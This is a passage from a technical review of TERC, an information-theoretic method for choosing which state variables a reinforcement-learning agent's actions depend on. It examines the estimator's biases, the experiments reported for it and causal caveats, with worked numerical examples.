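In *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, Westphal and colleagues replace counting with *mutual information neural estimation* (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. MINE compares real pairs with shuffled ones. A real pair is a state and the action the agent took in it. A shuffled pair combines a state with the action from some other step, which breaks any connection between the two. A neural network $F$ assigns a number to each pair, and training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as large as possible:

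$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[F] - \log_2 \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[2^F].$$

Whatever the network, this quantity never exceeds the true mutual information, a result known as the Donsker–Varadhan bound. It equals the mutual information when $F$ is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more common a pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones. (The usual version has natural logarithms and gives the same answer in different units.)

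For example, suppose the action copies a fair bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Let $F$ be $s$ when the bit and the action match and 0 when they differ. Real pairs always match and shuffled pairs match half the time, so the bound is $1 - \log_2(1 + 2^{-s})$. This is 0 bits for $s = 0$, 0.415 for $s = 1$, 0.830 for $s = 3$ and 0.999 for $s = 10$. Training raises $s$, so the estimate rises towards 1 bit.

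Westphal and colleagues estimate a removal score by training one network on all the state variables and another on all except the tested one, then subtracting the second network's estimate from the first's. Each network has a single hidden layer of 50 nodes. Training ranges from 2,000 steps for the Secret Key Game with 25 numbers to 100,000 for Lunar Lander.

The formula in the preprint's appendix differs from the bound only in placing the logarithm inside the average over shuffled pairs, where it cancels the exponential and leaves only the average of $F$. In the copied-bit example, the estimate would be $s/2$, which grows without limit as $s$ rises. This is probably a misprint, but anyone rebuilding the method from the preprint would need to put the logarithm outside the average.

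### Why the difference is not a bound

Each network's estimate falls short of the true mutual information by some amount. If the shortfall is $g$ with all the variables and $g_i$ without $X_i$, the estimated removal score is

$$\hat\Phi_i = \Phi_i + g_i - g.$$

The estimated score can be too low or too high. Suppose the state supplies 0.90 bits with or without $X_i$, so the true score is zero. If the networks estimate 0.80 bits with the variable and 0.85 without it, the estimated score is −0.05 bits, although a true removal score can't be negative. If they estimate 0.88 bits with it and 0.80 without it, the redundant variable appears to supply 0.08 bits.

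The second kind of error is likely when a redundant variable makes the network's task easier. Suppose the state records two variables and their product, and a policy responds to the product. Removing the product loses no information, but the network must then learn to multiply the two variables. If 50 nodes approximate this multiplication poorly, the product gets a positive score.

A single MINE estimate can also be too high, because the bound holds for true averages, not for averages over a finite sample. With 10,000 distinct states and continuous actions, a network that memorised every real pair could reach $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.3$ bits on those pairs, even if the actions did not depend on the states. A 50-node network can't memorise that much, but it can fit some chance patterns. On their synthetic data, Westphal and colleagues use batches of 10,000 pairs from a data set of 10,000 samples.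 A simple safeguard would be to calculate the final estimate on steps not used in training.

Even a perfectly trained network can give unreliable estimates when the mutual information is high. Song and Ermon proved in 2020 that, for such a network, the variance of the logarithmic term grows at least as fast as $(2^I - 1)/n$ when $n$ is large, where $I$ is the true mutual information in bits and $n$ is the number of shuffled pairs. This is because the average of $2^F$ depends on shuffled pairs that happen to look like real ones, and these become rarer as the mutual information rises. If the action copies a variable with $2^{20}$ equally likely values, only about one shuffled pair in a million matches, so a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none. *TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2025) cites related arguments by McAllester and Stratos that estimators built on this bound need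 exponentially large data sets.

This limit is less serious for agents with few actions. In Cart Pole, with two actions, the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit. In the Secret Key Game it can be several bits, but the true scores are also large. Each key takes one of 11 values, so for an agent that always guesses the secret correctly, removing a key raises the uncertainty about its guess by $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits. Errors of a tenth of a bit would not hide a score that large, but they matter for a variable whose score is a small fraction of a bit.

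### A near-copy that the estimator can't see

When a policy's action is $X_1$ plus Gaussian noise, both with variance 1, the removal score of $X_1$ is 0.5 bits. Adding a second sensor $X_2$ that has a correlation of 0.99 with $X_1$ reduces the score to 0.014 bits, as the Gaussian formula showed. The score falls because $X_2$ alone provides 0.486 of the 0.5 bits of information about the action, even though the policy ignores $X_2$.

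Suppose that both MINE networks are perfect and that each uses 10,000 real and 10,000 shuffled pairs. Each estimate then has a calculated standard error of about 0.018 bits. If the networks use separate batches, the standard error of their difference is about 0.025 bits, nearly twice the score, so the estimated score would be negative more than a quarter of the time.

The data do contain enough information to detect the effect of $X_1$, though. If both networks used the same real and shuffled pairs, most of their errors would cancel and the standard error would drop to about 0.0035 bits. A linear regression of the action on both sensors would need only about 400 independent steps to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. But regression works so well here because the relationship is linear, which an analyst usually doesn't know in advance.

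If $X_1$ seems to have a score of zero, sequential deletion may discard it and keep $X_2$. This loses only 0.014 bits, but it wrongly identifies $X_2$ as the sensor the policy reads. The naive approach would discard both sensors and lose the whole 0.5 bits. When scores are estimated, near-redundancy is enough to make this approach fail.

### The null-model rule

Since estimated scores are rarely exactly zero, Westphal and colleagues decide which ones count as positive by comparing them with the scores of a random variable, which they add to the recorded state after training the agent. The agent never saw this variable, so the variable's true score is zero and its estimated scores show how much noise to expect. They calculate each score over ten runs, assume that the estimates are normally distributed, and compute a 95% confidence interval for each variable. A variable's score counts as positive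 if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of the random variable's interval.

In the near-copy example, averaging ten independent runs would reduce the standard error from 0.025 to about 0.008 bits, so each interval would extend about 0.015 bits either side of its average. The intervals for $X_1$ and the null variable would separate only if their averages differed by about 0.031 bits, which is more than twice the true score, so the rule would keep $X_1$ about 7% of the time.

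The same strictness also reduces false positives. If all the errors are independent and normal, an irrelevant variable passes only about 0.3% of the time, far below the 5% one might expect from 95% intervals. This matters when a state has many variables. In the Secret Key Game with 50 numbers, 47 are irrelevant. With independent tests at a 5% error rate, at least one of them would pass about 91% of the time. Under the stricter rule, the chance is at most about 13%.

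These figures hold only if the ten runs capture every source of error. Runs that reuse the same trajectories differ in how the networks train and which batches they use, but any chance association between a variable and the action is the same in all of them. Averaging more runs would narrow the intervals without removing that association. If the null variable also kept the same values in every run, then with enough runs the rule would pass about half of all irrelevant variables, those whose chance association was stronger than the null variable's.

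Chance associations between two variables are stronger when both are correlated from one step to the next. Suppose an irrelevant room temperature and a slowly changing action each have a step-to-step correlation of 0.95. Their chance correlation over 10,000 steps is typically as large as it would be over about 500 independent steps. A null variable drawn afresh at every step lacks this step-to-step correlation, so its chance scores would average about a twentieth of the temperature's.

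A memoryless policy partly avoids this problem. It draws new randomness at each step, so given the full state, the remaining variation in the actions is uncorrelated over time. But if the network misses some of the state's influence, the missed part may drift along with the temperature. A fairer null variable would be the temperature record from a different episode, which drifts in the same way but has no connection to these actions.

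Even that comparison would not settle the near-copy case, because null variables, unlike near-copies, are independent of the other state variables. The hypothesis being tested is that a variable is irrelevant *once the others are known*. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no test of this hypothesis works in general for continuous variables. If a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every distribution in which the hypothesis is true, it can't detect any real dependence more than 5% of the time.

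If the room temperature reading encodes the value of $X_1$ from the tenth decimal place onwards, $X_1$ is redundant. In any realistic data set, however, $X_1$ will look indispensable, just as it would if those decimals were random. A test that never mistakes a redundant $X_1$ for an indispensable one therefore can't detect $X_1$ when the decimals are random. Every practical method therefore assumes that such hidden relationships don't occur. TERC assumes that a small network can learn the relevant relationships about equally well with and without the tested variable.

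TERC's proofs also assume exact scores. Laber and coauthors are more explicit in their 2023 preprint on sequential knockoffs, where they emphasise that their guarantee of a sufficient state relies on a consistent selection algorithm. Such an algorithm selects the right variables with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow.

### Small losses add up

Sequential deletion can also lose a large amount of information in steps that are each too small to detect. By the chain rule, the losses from successive deletions add up, and a threshold limits only the loss at each step.

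States that stack successive readings of one sensor are especially vulnerable. Suppose the state contains the latest 20 readings of a sensor, each with a correlation of 0.99 with the next and no other link to the rest of the series. The policy responds to the newest reading as it did to $X_1$ above. If the algorithm tests the newest reading first and works backwards, the true scores are:

| Readings deleted | Score of the last one deleted | Total lost | Information left |
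|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.486 bits |
| 5 | 0.012 bits | 0.066 bits | 0.434 bits |
| 10 | 0.010 bits | 0.121 bits | 0.379 bits |
| 19 | 0.008 bits | 0.199 bits | 0.301 bits |

Every score in the table is below the 0.031-bit gap that the null-model rule required in the near-copy example. The algorithm could therefore delete 19 readings and keep only the oldest, losing 40% of the information. If it tested the oldest reading first, it would correctly keep only the newest.

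Independent variables with weak effects can be deleted in the same way. Suppose the action is a sum of 40 independent Gaussian variables plus noise, and each variable contributes 2% as much variance as the noise. Each deletion removes at most 0.0143 bits of information about the action, but deleting all 40 variables removes 0.42 bits. The algorithm might return an empty set even though the state explains 44% of the variance in the action.

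An analyst can catch both failures by comparing the final set with the full state directly. A loss of 0.2 or 0.4 bits is much easier to detect than a series of losses of about 0.01 bits each. If the loss is large, the analyst can put variables back or repeat the procedure in a different order.

### Newer estimators

Several recent methods for estimating transfer entropy could be adapted to estimate removal scores, because both quantities are conditional mutual information. The analyst would condition on the other state variables instead of the target's past.

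Galeano Muñoz and colleagues estimate conditional mutual information with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network best known for generating images. Their method, TENDE, adds increasing amounts of noise to the target. At each noise level, the network estimates the direction in which the target's probability density rises fastest, once with the source's value as an input and once without it. If the source carries no extra information, the two directions are the same. Adding up the squared difference between them over the noise levels gives the conditional mutual information.

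In this form the estimate can't be negative, but errors in the network will raise scores that should be zero, so an analyst would still need a null model. The researchers also propose versions that subtract two separate estimates, as TERC does. They compare TENDE with nearest-neighbour, copula, cross-entropy and Donsker–Varadhan estimators (the same family as MINE), and report that TENDE is more accurate and robust on synthetic benchmarks and real data.

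TENDE assumes that variables have probability densities, so Pendulum, whose actions are continuous, would be a natural first test. Cart Pole's action is a choice between two pushes, so it has no density. But conditional mutual information is symmetric, so an analyst could try adding the noise to the state variable instead and treating the push as a known input. Exact copies would still be a problem, because a variable that the others determine has no density once they are known. TENDE also treats overlapping stretches of a time series as independent samples, so it doesn't solve the problem of correlated steps.

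Kornai, Silva and Nikolaou (2025), in *AGM-TE*, estimate transfer entropy by training two forecasting models and measuring how much better one predicts than the other. They report state-of-the-art accuracy and data efficiency on a suite of more than 100 estimation tasks. They also recovered brain connectivity patterns that agreed with known anatomy, using recordings with more than 250 dimensions. The method can condition on other processes, which makes it a good candidate for TERC. One model would predict the action from the whole state, and the other from the state without the tested variable. One drawback, noted by Galeano Muñoz and colleagues, is that the analyst must choose a parametric form for the predicted distributions. Because both models are imperfect, the estimate can also be too high or too low, as with the difference between two MINE estimates.

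Kirkley's measure may be more suitable for tasks with discrete states and actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. It accounts more precisely for the information in a finite record, which is meant to address the bias from sparse counts and the lack of a significance test. Using it for TERC would require rederiving it with the other state variables in place of the target's past.

None of these results comes from a trained agent's policy. TERC's 2024 experiments use MINE. The tests of TENDE and AGM-TE described here use time series, so they don't show how accurately either method would estimate removal scores.

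*Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling* (2024) starts from a known probabilistic model of a system instead of a data set, and adds up the information transferred at every step of a trajectory, given the target's whole past. The result is transfer entropy in the strict sense, which can be zero for a variable that the policy reads at every step. But using known probabilities is valuable for TERC, because an analyst who has the agent, and not just its logs, already knows the probability of every action in every state.

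That knowledge gives half of the removal score almost for free. The uncertainty that remains when the whole state is known, $H(A|\mathcal{X})$, is the average entropy of the policy's own action probabilities over the recorded states. Only $H(A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i})$ needs a trained model. If a model $q$ predicts the action without seeing $X_i$, its average surprise is at least $H(A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i})$, so

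$$\Phi_i \le \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i})] - H(A|\mathcal{X}).$$

The average surprise of a model that predicts actions without a given variable, minus $H(A|\mathcal{X})$, is an upper bound on that variable's score, apart from sampling error on steps that the model didn't train on. The difference between two MINE estimates doesn't give such a bound. For the Cart Pole policy that pushes towards the lean on a random 80% of steps, $H(A|\mathcal{X})$ is 0.722 bits. If a model without the cart's position has an average surprise of 0.725 bits, the position's score is at most about 0.003 bits and the analyst can safely delete the position. If the surprise is 0.80 bits, either the position matters or the model is poor.

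The same bound applies to a whole set of deleted variables. A single model that sees only the selected variables gives an upper bound on the total loss from all the deletions, however small each individual loss was.

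## What have experiments on agents found?

In *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi tested TERC on two artificial data sets, a number-guessing game, three physics tasks and the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each test, they estimated every variable's score over ten runs and kept the variables whose scores were clearly higher than that of an added random variable. For the agent tasks, they then trained new agents on the selected variables, with five runs per experiment.

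The TERC study applied the same selection rule to two rival methods: ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI), which is designed to give copies of a variable equal importance, and permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance worsens when a variable's values are shuffled. UMFI was chosen because its running time, like TERC's, grows in proportion to the number of variables.

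| Test | Recorded variables | TERC kept | UMFI kept | Permutation importance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial data sets | 6 | 3, a minimum set | None | None |
| Secret Key Game | 25 or 50 | The 3 keys | The 3 keys | 2 of the 3 keys |
| Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Pendulum | The usual state plus random numbers | All the usual variables | All the usual variables | Some of the usual variables |
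| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9 past rounds | The intended rounds | A wrong set | A wrong set |

TERC found the intended variables every time. But some of the tests were much easier than others, and in one of them the intended variables may not be the minimum set.

### Artificial data with copied variables

Each artificial data set has 10,000 samples of six binary variables. Three of them are independent fair bits, and the target is 1 when those three bits are equal and 0 otherwise. Westphal and colleagues call this function a three-way XOR, but their description matches the all-equal policy from the earlier examples, which is easier for pairwise methods than a three-way XOR.

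The Four Redundant Variables data set contains three bits and three copies of the first bit. Two Redundant Triplets contains three bits and one copy of each. The first data set has four minimum sets and the second has eight, all with three variables. TERC returned one of these sets for each data set, while both competing methods selected no variables.

Westphal and colleagues attribute the competing methods' failure to redundancy that goes beyond pairs of variables, but this doesn't explain why permutation importance failed. They ran it with ridge regression, a linear model, and no single bit is correlated with the all-equal target. The fitted model therefore predicts nearly the same value for every sample, and shuffling a column changes almost nothing. The same failure would have occurred if the data had contained no copies. When they later used a random forest on data with one copy of each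 bit, permutation importance kept all six variables.

UMFI's failure is also odd because it kept too few variables. An exact calculation gives all six variables an importance of 0.5 bits in both data sets, so an ideal version of the method would have kept too many. The failure probably came from how the software transformed binary data or estimated the importance, and it provides little evidence about UMFI's definition.

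These data sets test whether an algorithm can keep one copy and discard the rest, which the naive approach can't do, but they test little else. Neither contains a variable unrelated to the target, and the 10,000 samples cover only eight combinations of values, so each combination occurs about 1,250 times and estimation is easy. Because every irreducible set has three variables, sequential deletion will also find a minimum set if its estimates are good enough.

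### The Secret Key Game

The Secret Key Game gives the agent a list of 25 or 50 whole numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 10. The same three positions hold the keys throughout training, and the others hold decoys. The agent makes one guess per episode, and its reward is minus the distance between its guess and the secret.

The secret comes from a curve. Call the three keys $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The game fits a quadratic through the points $(1,y_1)$, $(2,y_2)$ and $(3,y_3)$, and the secret is the height of the curve at zero. Solving for that height gives

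$$\text{secret} = 3y_1 - 3y_2 + y_3.$$

For the keys 3, 8 and 7, the secret is $9 - 24 + 7 = -8$, although Westphal and colleagues print −7 in their worked example. The secret can range from −30 to 40, and the agent may guess any whole number from −40 to 40.

With 25 numbers, TERC and UMFI both selected exactly the three keys, while permutation importance found two of them. The one it missed may well be $y_3$, because shuffling $y_3$ raises a linear model's squared error only a ninth as much as shuffling either of the other keys. Westphal and colleagues report similar results for 50 numbers. Agents that saw only the three keys earned more reward than agents that saw the whole list.

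The game looks like a test of synergy, since the agent needs all three keys to calculate the secret. But the formula is a weighted sum, and each key is informative alone. For an agent that always guesses correctly, an exact calculation gives:

| Variable | Mutual information with the guess | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.55 bits | 3.46 bits |
| $y_2$ | 0.55 bits | 3.46 bits |
| $y_3$ | 1.63 bits | 3.46 bits |
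| Any decoy | 0 | 0 |

The third key has a small weight but the highest mutual information, because it determines the remainder when the secret is divided by 3. With enough data, the simplest pairwise ranking would put all three keys above every decoy. The game therefore shows that TERC can find three useful variables among 50, but not that it works better than pairwise methods.

A small change to the game would make pairwise methods fail as they do on XOR. Westphal and colleagues took the idea for the game from Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method for splitting a secret among several people. Shamir's method uses arithmetic with remainders, which ensures that anyone who holds too few keys learns nothing about the secret. If the game defined the secret as the remainder of $3y_1 - 3y_2 + y_3$ after division by 11, any two keys together would carry no information about it, while each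 key's removal score would still be 3.46 bits. This version might also be much harder for an agent to learn.

The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of variables, but the experiment also suggests that the computation needed for each reliable test can grow much faster. For 25 numbers, Westphal and colleagues trained each estimation network for 2,000 steps on batches of 5,000 pairs. For 50 numbers, they used 20,000 steps and batches of 10,000, which is 20 times as many pairs per network. With twice as many variables to score, the total computation was about 40 times greater.

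### Physics tasks with added noise

The three physics tasks, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Pendulum, have predefined states. Westphal and colleagues added random variables to these states, three of them in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, drawn uniformly between −5 and 5. They then trained agents on the enlarged states until performance settled. They used PPO for Pendulum, and for the other two tasks an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates future reward.

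TERC and UMFI rejected all the random variables and kept all the original ones. Permutation importance missed some of the original variables. The researchers had again used a linear model for permutation importance, but they halved the number of decision trees in UMFI for two of the tasks, which improved its results on Cart Pole. Agents trained on the original variables learned faster than those trained on the enlarged state. Since TERC and UMFI chose the same variables, the learning curves don't show which method is better.

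The Cart Pole result is a useful but modest check that the estimator works on a real policy with continuous inputs. It is modest because the added numbers had no connection to anything else. Their mutual information with the action is zero, as is their removal score, so a method that tests each variable alone could reject them just as well. TERC kept every variable that the designers of these tasks had chosen and removed only those the experimenters had added.

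The largest speed gain, the 2.6-fold faster inference that Westphal and colleagues reported in 2026, comes from the Secret Key Game with 50 numbers, 47 of which are decoys. A benchmark site's listing of the paper also gives 1.33 for Cart Pole, but as throughput relative to Gymnasium, the software library that provides the task, so this figure may not measure the effect of a smaller state. A designer whose state has few useless inputs should expect a gain much smaller than 2.6-fold.

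### Scores at different stages of training

Westphal and colleagues also divided each training run into quarters and calculated the scores for each quarter. They interpreted the changes in the scores as stages in what the agent had learned.

In Cart Pole, only the pole's angular velocity had an appreciable score in the first quarter of training. The researchers' explanation is that the agent had learned to push according to the direction in which the pole was turning, and did so until the cart reached the end of the track. In the second quarter, the scores of the cart's position and velocity rose as the agent began to avoid the ends. By the fourth quarter, the agent could stay near the centre, and the score of the cart's position had fallen. In trajectories from the fully trained agent (total reward above 475 out of 500), the pole's angle had become more important and the other three variables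 less so.

The Lunar Lander scores followed a similar progression. The score for the lander's angle rose first, as the agent learned to stay upright. The scores for speed and position rose in the second and third quarters, when it was learning to fly around. In the last quarter, and in successful landings, the actions depended more on a variable that records whether the lander's legs are touching the ground.

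These accounts show why an engineer might want scores over time as well as a final list. They are plausible, but the scores don't establish them. An agent that lands more often spends more steps on the ground, so the leg sensor's score can rise even if the agent's response to the sensor stays the same. A falling score can mean that the agent now encounters a narrower range of situations. To check the explanation about the track, one could place the cart near an end and see which way a saved copy of the agent from each quarter pushes it.

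The interpretation of the Pendulum results depends on what the labels $x$ and $y$ mean. Westphal and colleagues report that the actions came to depend on the angular velocity and the $y$ position of the pendulum's tip while the agent was learning to swing it up. The score of the $x$ position rose later, which they attribute to small side-to-side corrections near the top. This explanation makes sense if $x$ is horizontal, but in the task's standard observation $x$ is the cosine of the angle from upright, which gives the tip's height, and $y$ is the sine, which gives its sideways position. If their graphs use the standard labels, the agent relied on sideways position during the swing and on height during the balancing, which needs a different explanation.

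The clearest evidence of learning comes from the Secret Key Game, where the scores of the three keys rose during training. The game draws its numbers at random whatever the agent does, so a change in the situations the agent meets can't explain the rise. The agent must have become more responsive to the keys, less random in its guesses, or both.

### Choosing how much history to remember

The last test concerns memory in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent's opponent plays Tit-For-N-Tats, defecting only after the agent has defected $N$ times in a row. The best reply is to defect $N-1$ times, cooperate once and repeat. To play this way, the agent must remember its last $N-1$ moves, since it should cooperate only when all of them were defections.

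Westphal and colleagues trained agents with tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every combination of state and action. The state contained the last nine rounds, with both players' moves in a round treated as one variable. They report that TERC identified the right history length against every Tit-For-$N$-Tats opponent, while UMFI and permutation importance did not. Agents trained with fewer than $N-1$ rounds of memory settled on worse strategies. They needed two rounds against Tit-For-3-Tats and nine against Tit-For-10-Tats.

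Of the agent tasks, playing against Tit-For-10-Tats most clearly favours a conditional method. When the agent plays the best reply, its moves repeat every ten rounds. Removing any one of the nine remembered rounds makes two of the ten positions in the cycle indistinguishable, so no smaller set of rounds would be sufficient, and each round's removal score is 0.2 bits. The mutual information between a single round and the next move is only 0.016 bits, which a pairwise method could easily lose in noise.

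For shorter cycles the intended answer isn't the minimum set. Westphal and colleagues note that the moves of an agent playing optimally against Tit-For-3-Tats repeat every three rounds, so that the variables for rounds three apart are copies of each other. The same reasoning applies to the action itself:

| Next move | One round ago | Two rounds ago | Three rounds ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
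| Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

The agent's next move is always the same as its move three rounds ago, so that round alone is a sufficient set. The two most recent rounds are also sufficient together, but neither is enough alone. They therefore form an irreducible set with one more variable than the minimum.

The answer therefore depends on the order of testing. If Algorithm 2 tests the oldest round first, it ends with the two latest rounds, as Westphal and colleagues intended. If it tests the newest first, it deletes eight rounds and keeps only the one from nine rounds ago. A forward search would pick a single round at its first step and stop. Westphal and colleagues say that the variables can be tested in any order, and that the condition for their minimum-set theorem holds in all their experiments. But the theorem actually requires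 all irreducible sets to have the same size, and the sets here differ in size.

Exploration could make the intended answer correct. Q-learning agents usually make some random moves, which break the repetition. After such a move, an agent with a good strategy uses its latest moves to decide what to do, and the move from three rounds ago no longer predicts its choice perfectly. The two latest rounds would then predict the agent's behaviour better than any copy could. But the exact redundancy that Westphal and colleagues use to explain the task's difficulty would also disappear.

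### Evidence from other researchers and larger agents

No group other than TERC's developers appears to have repeated these experiments. The most closely related independent work measures how much information the whole state provides about the action, without identifying which variables provide it.

Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a simulated robot arm for 200,000 steps to reach targets in three dimensions. The state was the arm's distance from the target in each dimension, and the action was a movement of the hand. They divided both into ranges, giving 1,000 possible states and 343 possible actions, and calculated entropies by counting. They ran four random seeds and report one in detail, saying the others looked the same.

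| Quantity | First 5,000 steps | All 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the state | 3.39 bits | 4.44 bits |
| Entropy of the action | 8.37 bits | 6.68 bits |
| Mutual information between them | 0.84 bits | 2.83 bits |

The information that the state provides about the action more than tripled. This agrees with the rising scores of the keys in the Secret Key Game, which a different team found on a different task with a different estimator. Subtracting the last row from the one above gives the uncertainty about the action that remains when the state is known, which fell from 7.53 to 3.85 bits. So part of the rise reflects a less random policy.

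The first figure is probably too high because it comes from too few steps. An entropy of 3.39 bits corresponds to an agent dividing its time evenly among about ten states. If the agent did this for its first 5,000 steps and chose among the 343 actions at random, each combination of state and action would occur between one and two times on average. The estimate would then show about 0.5 bits of information even though the actions didn't depend on the state. This error is much smaller with 200,000 steps, so the true rise may be larger than the reported one. However, the later figure pools every step since the start of training, so it describes a mixture of early and late policies, not the finished agent.

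Reid and colleagues write that mutual information rose from 29.8% to 37.3% of the state's entropy, but the values in their table give a rise from about 25% to 64%. The share increased either way, although the percentages in the text aren't reliable enough to quote.

They also froze the trained policy and added noise to its observations or its actions. Observation noise reduced all the information measures, especially the link between states and actions. Action noise mainly made the next state harder to predict from the action and left the link between state and action intact. This difference could help an engineer tell a faulty sensor from a faulty motor, but identifying which sensor had failed would require a score for each variable.

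In a follow-up, *The Informational Cost of Agency*, the same group (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) used a larger control task, monitoring 21 trained agents that controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Their main measure is the information that the state and action together provide about the next state, divided by the sum of the entropies of the state, action and next state. Monitoring this measure and three related ones detected 89.3% of 168 disturbances, while monitoring the reward with the same threshold detected 44.0%.

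That comparison gave the information measures four chances to raise an alarm and reward only one. Four independent signals, each only as sensitive as reward, would together detect $1 - 0.56^4 = 90\%$ of the disturbances. The two percentages therefore don't show that any single information measure is more sensitive than reward. The study shows that researchers can calculate such quantities continuously for a continuous-control agent from its inputs and outputs alone. However, Hafez and colleagues use them to detect faults, not to select variables.

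Researchers have also applied the idea to agents built on large language models. In *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gui and colleagues find that the written reasoning of such agents can drift towards generic templates with little connection to the task. Because the text still varies, its entropy does not reveal the drift. They therefore split the entropy into the part that remains when the input is fixed and the part that depends on the input, which is the mutual information. The same distinction separates a random Cart Pole agent from one that responds to the pole. As in the robot studies, though, they treat the input as a single variable.

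### Harder tests

The most obvious gap in the tests of TERC is the lack of distractors that correlate with useful variables. In every agent task except the Prisoner's Dilemma, the variables that TERC had to reject were independent random numbers. Real states contain second sensors, smoothed readings and values calculated from other variables. The earlier calculation for two sensors with a correlation of 0.99 suggests that the selection rule would often discard the sensor that the policy uses, even with a perfectly trained estimator. A simple experiment would be to give the Cart Pole agent a second, noisy reading of the pole's angle and vary the noise to find how much is needed before TERC reliably tells the two readings apart.

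None of the agents used images. An image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common size in Atari experiments, has 7,056 variables, so one pass of Algorithm 2 at ten runs per score would require more than 70,000 trained networks. The scores would also be hard to interpret, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and a network can often use one in place of another. An analyst could instead score a few features extracted from the image, but someone would have to choose them first.

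Another weakness is that the experiments compare TERC with UMFI and permutation importance, neither of which estimates the same quantity as TERC. The comparisons therefore don't show whether TERC uses conditional information better than earlier methods do. *Causal Feature Selection via Transfer Entropy* (Bonetti, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) had proposed a selection method based on transfer entropy. Westphal and colleagues cite it among methods that need more computation than theirs, but they don't compare its selections with TERC's. TERC's developers later compared TERC with the conditional method of Wollstadt and colleagues, but they used artificial data, not agents.

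Sequential knockoffs would also be a strong method to compare with TERC, because they are designed for reinforcement learning and can work with any learning algorithm. Laber and coauthors published the method in the Journal of the American Statistical Association in May 2026, with a proof that it selects the right variables in large samples. They report that it beat several competing methods both in choosing variables and in the quality of the policy learned afterwards. They have released their code, so a direct comparison on the same trajectories should be feasible, as long as it accounts for TERC being meant to find variables that predict a particular agent's actions rather than those that matter to the task, which sequential knockoffs are meant to find.

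A much simpler method might make a separate selection step unnecessary in some tasks. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) give the agent an attention mask, a set of weights on the state variables that is learned during training. In small artificial tasks, the mask suppressed distracting variables and made the agent's estimates of future reward more accurate. TERC can reject independent noise only after an agent has learned to ignore it, so for this kind of distractor an analyst should first check whether a mask can suppress it during the original training run.

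## Do the selected variables cause the actions or only predict them?

TERC's scores show which variables predict an unfamiliar agent's actions, but they don't establish that the policy uses those variables as inputs. The scores use probabilities such as $P(A|X=x)$, the chance of an action on steps where $X$ happened to equal $x$. A causal claim concerns $P(A|do(X=x))$, the chance of the action when someone sets $X$ to $x$. These probabilities differ when a third factor influences both $X$ and the action. Two policies that produce the same records get the same scores, even if they work differently inside.

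### When the records mislead

Suppose a network reads $X_1$ and ignores an exact copy of it, $X_4$. Sequential deletion keeps whichever copy it tests last, so half of all testing orders end with $X_4$ on the list. More data would not help, since at least four different policies fit the same records:

| Policy | Both are 0 | Both are 1 | Only $X_1$ is 1 | Only $X_4$ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy $X_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
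| Copy $X_4$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 1 if both are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 1 if either is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The records contain only situations in which both variables are 0 or both are 1, where all four policies agree. This hardly matters for building a smaller state, because a newly trained agent can use either copy. But if the copies come from two physical sensors, an engineer who protects only the one on the list may protect the one the agent ignores.

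A variable can also look irrelevant because it hardly varied. Suppose a Cart Pole policy pushes towards the lean in the middle of the track, but always pushes back towards the centre near either end. The pole leans each way equally often wherever the cart is, and the cart visits both ends equally often. An observer who knows only the lean predicts the wrong push on half of the steps near an end. If those steps make up a share $q$ of the record, the position's removal score is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q/2$:

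| Share of steps near an end | Removal score of the position |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.469 bits |
| 2% | 0.081 bits |
| 0.2% | 0.011 bits |
| 0 | 0 |

The policy is the same in every row, so the fall in the position's score that Westphal and colleagues found late in Cart Pole training may reflect only a change in where the cart went. The agent may still have steered away from the ends of the track as strongly as before.

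Data from a narrow range of conditions can hide large differences between agents. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained one agent with the reward placed anywhere in a room and another with the reward placed only in the southern part. When the reward was in the south, both agents succeeded on more than 96% of runs. When the researchers moved it north, the first agent's success rate stayed near 99%, while the second's fell to 23%.

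Pooling data from across training can also make a variable predict the action even though no version of the policy uses it, as with the agent that switched from pushing left to pushing right. Suppose an agent always takes action 0 in the first half of the data and action 1 in the second. Its motor warms up over the same period, so the temperature reads "low" on 90% of the early steps and "high" on 90% of the late ones. The temperature then provides 0.531 bits of information about the action in the pooled data, but none within either half.

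The chain rule limits how large this error can be. If $V$ records which version was acting, then

$$\Phi_i \le I(X_i;A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i},V) + I(X_i;V|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i}).$$

The first term is the average of the scores calculated separately for each version. The second is how much information the variable gives about which version was acting, given the other variables. The second term is zero for a decoy in the Secret Key Game, because the game draws its numbers the same way throughout training. It is probably positive for the cart's position, because a skilled agent keeps the cart closer to the centre.

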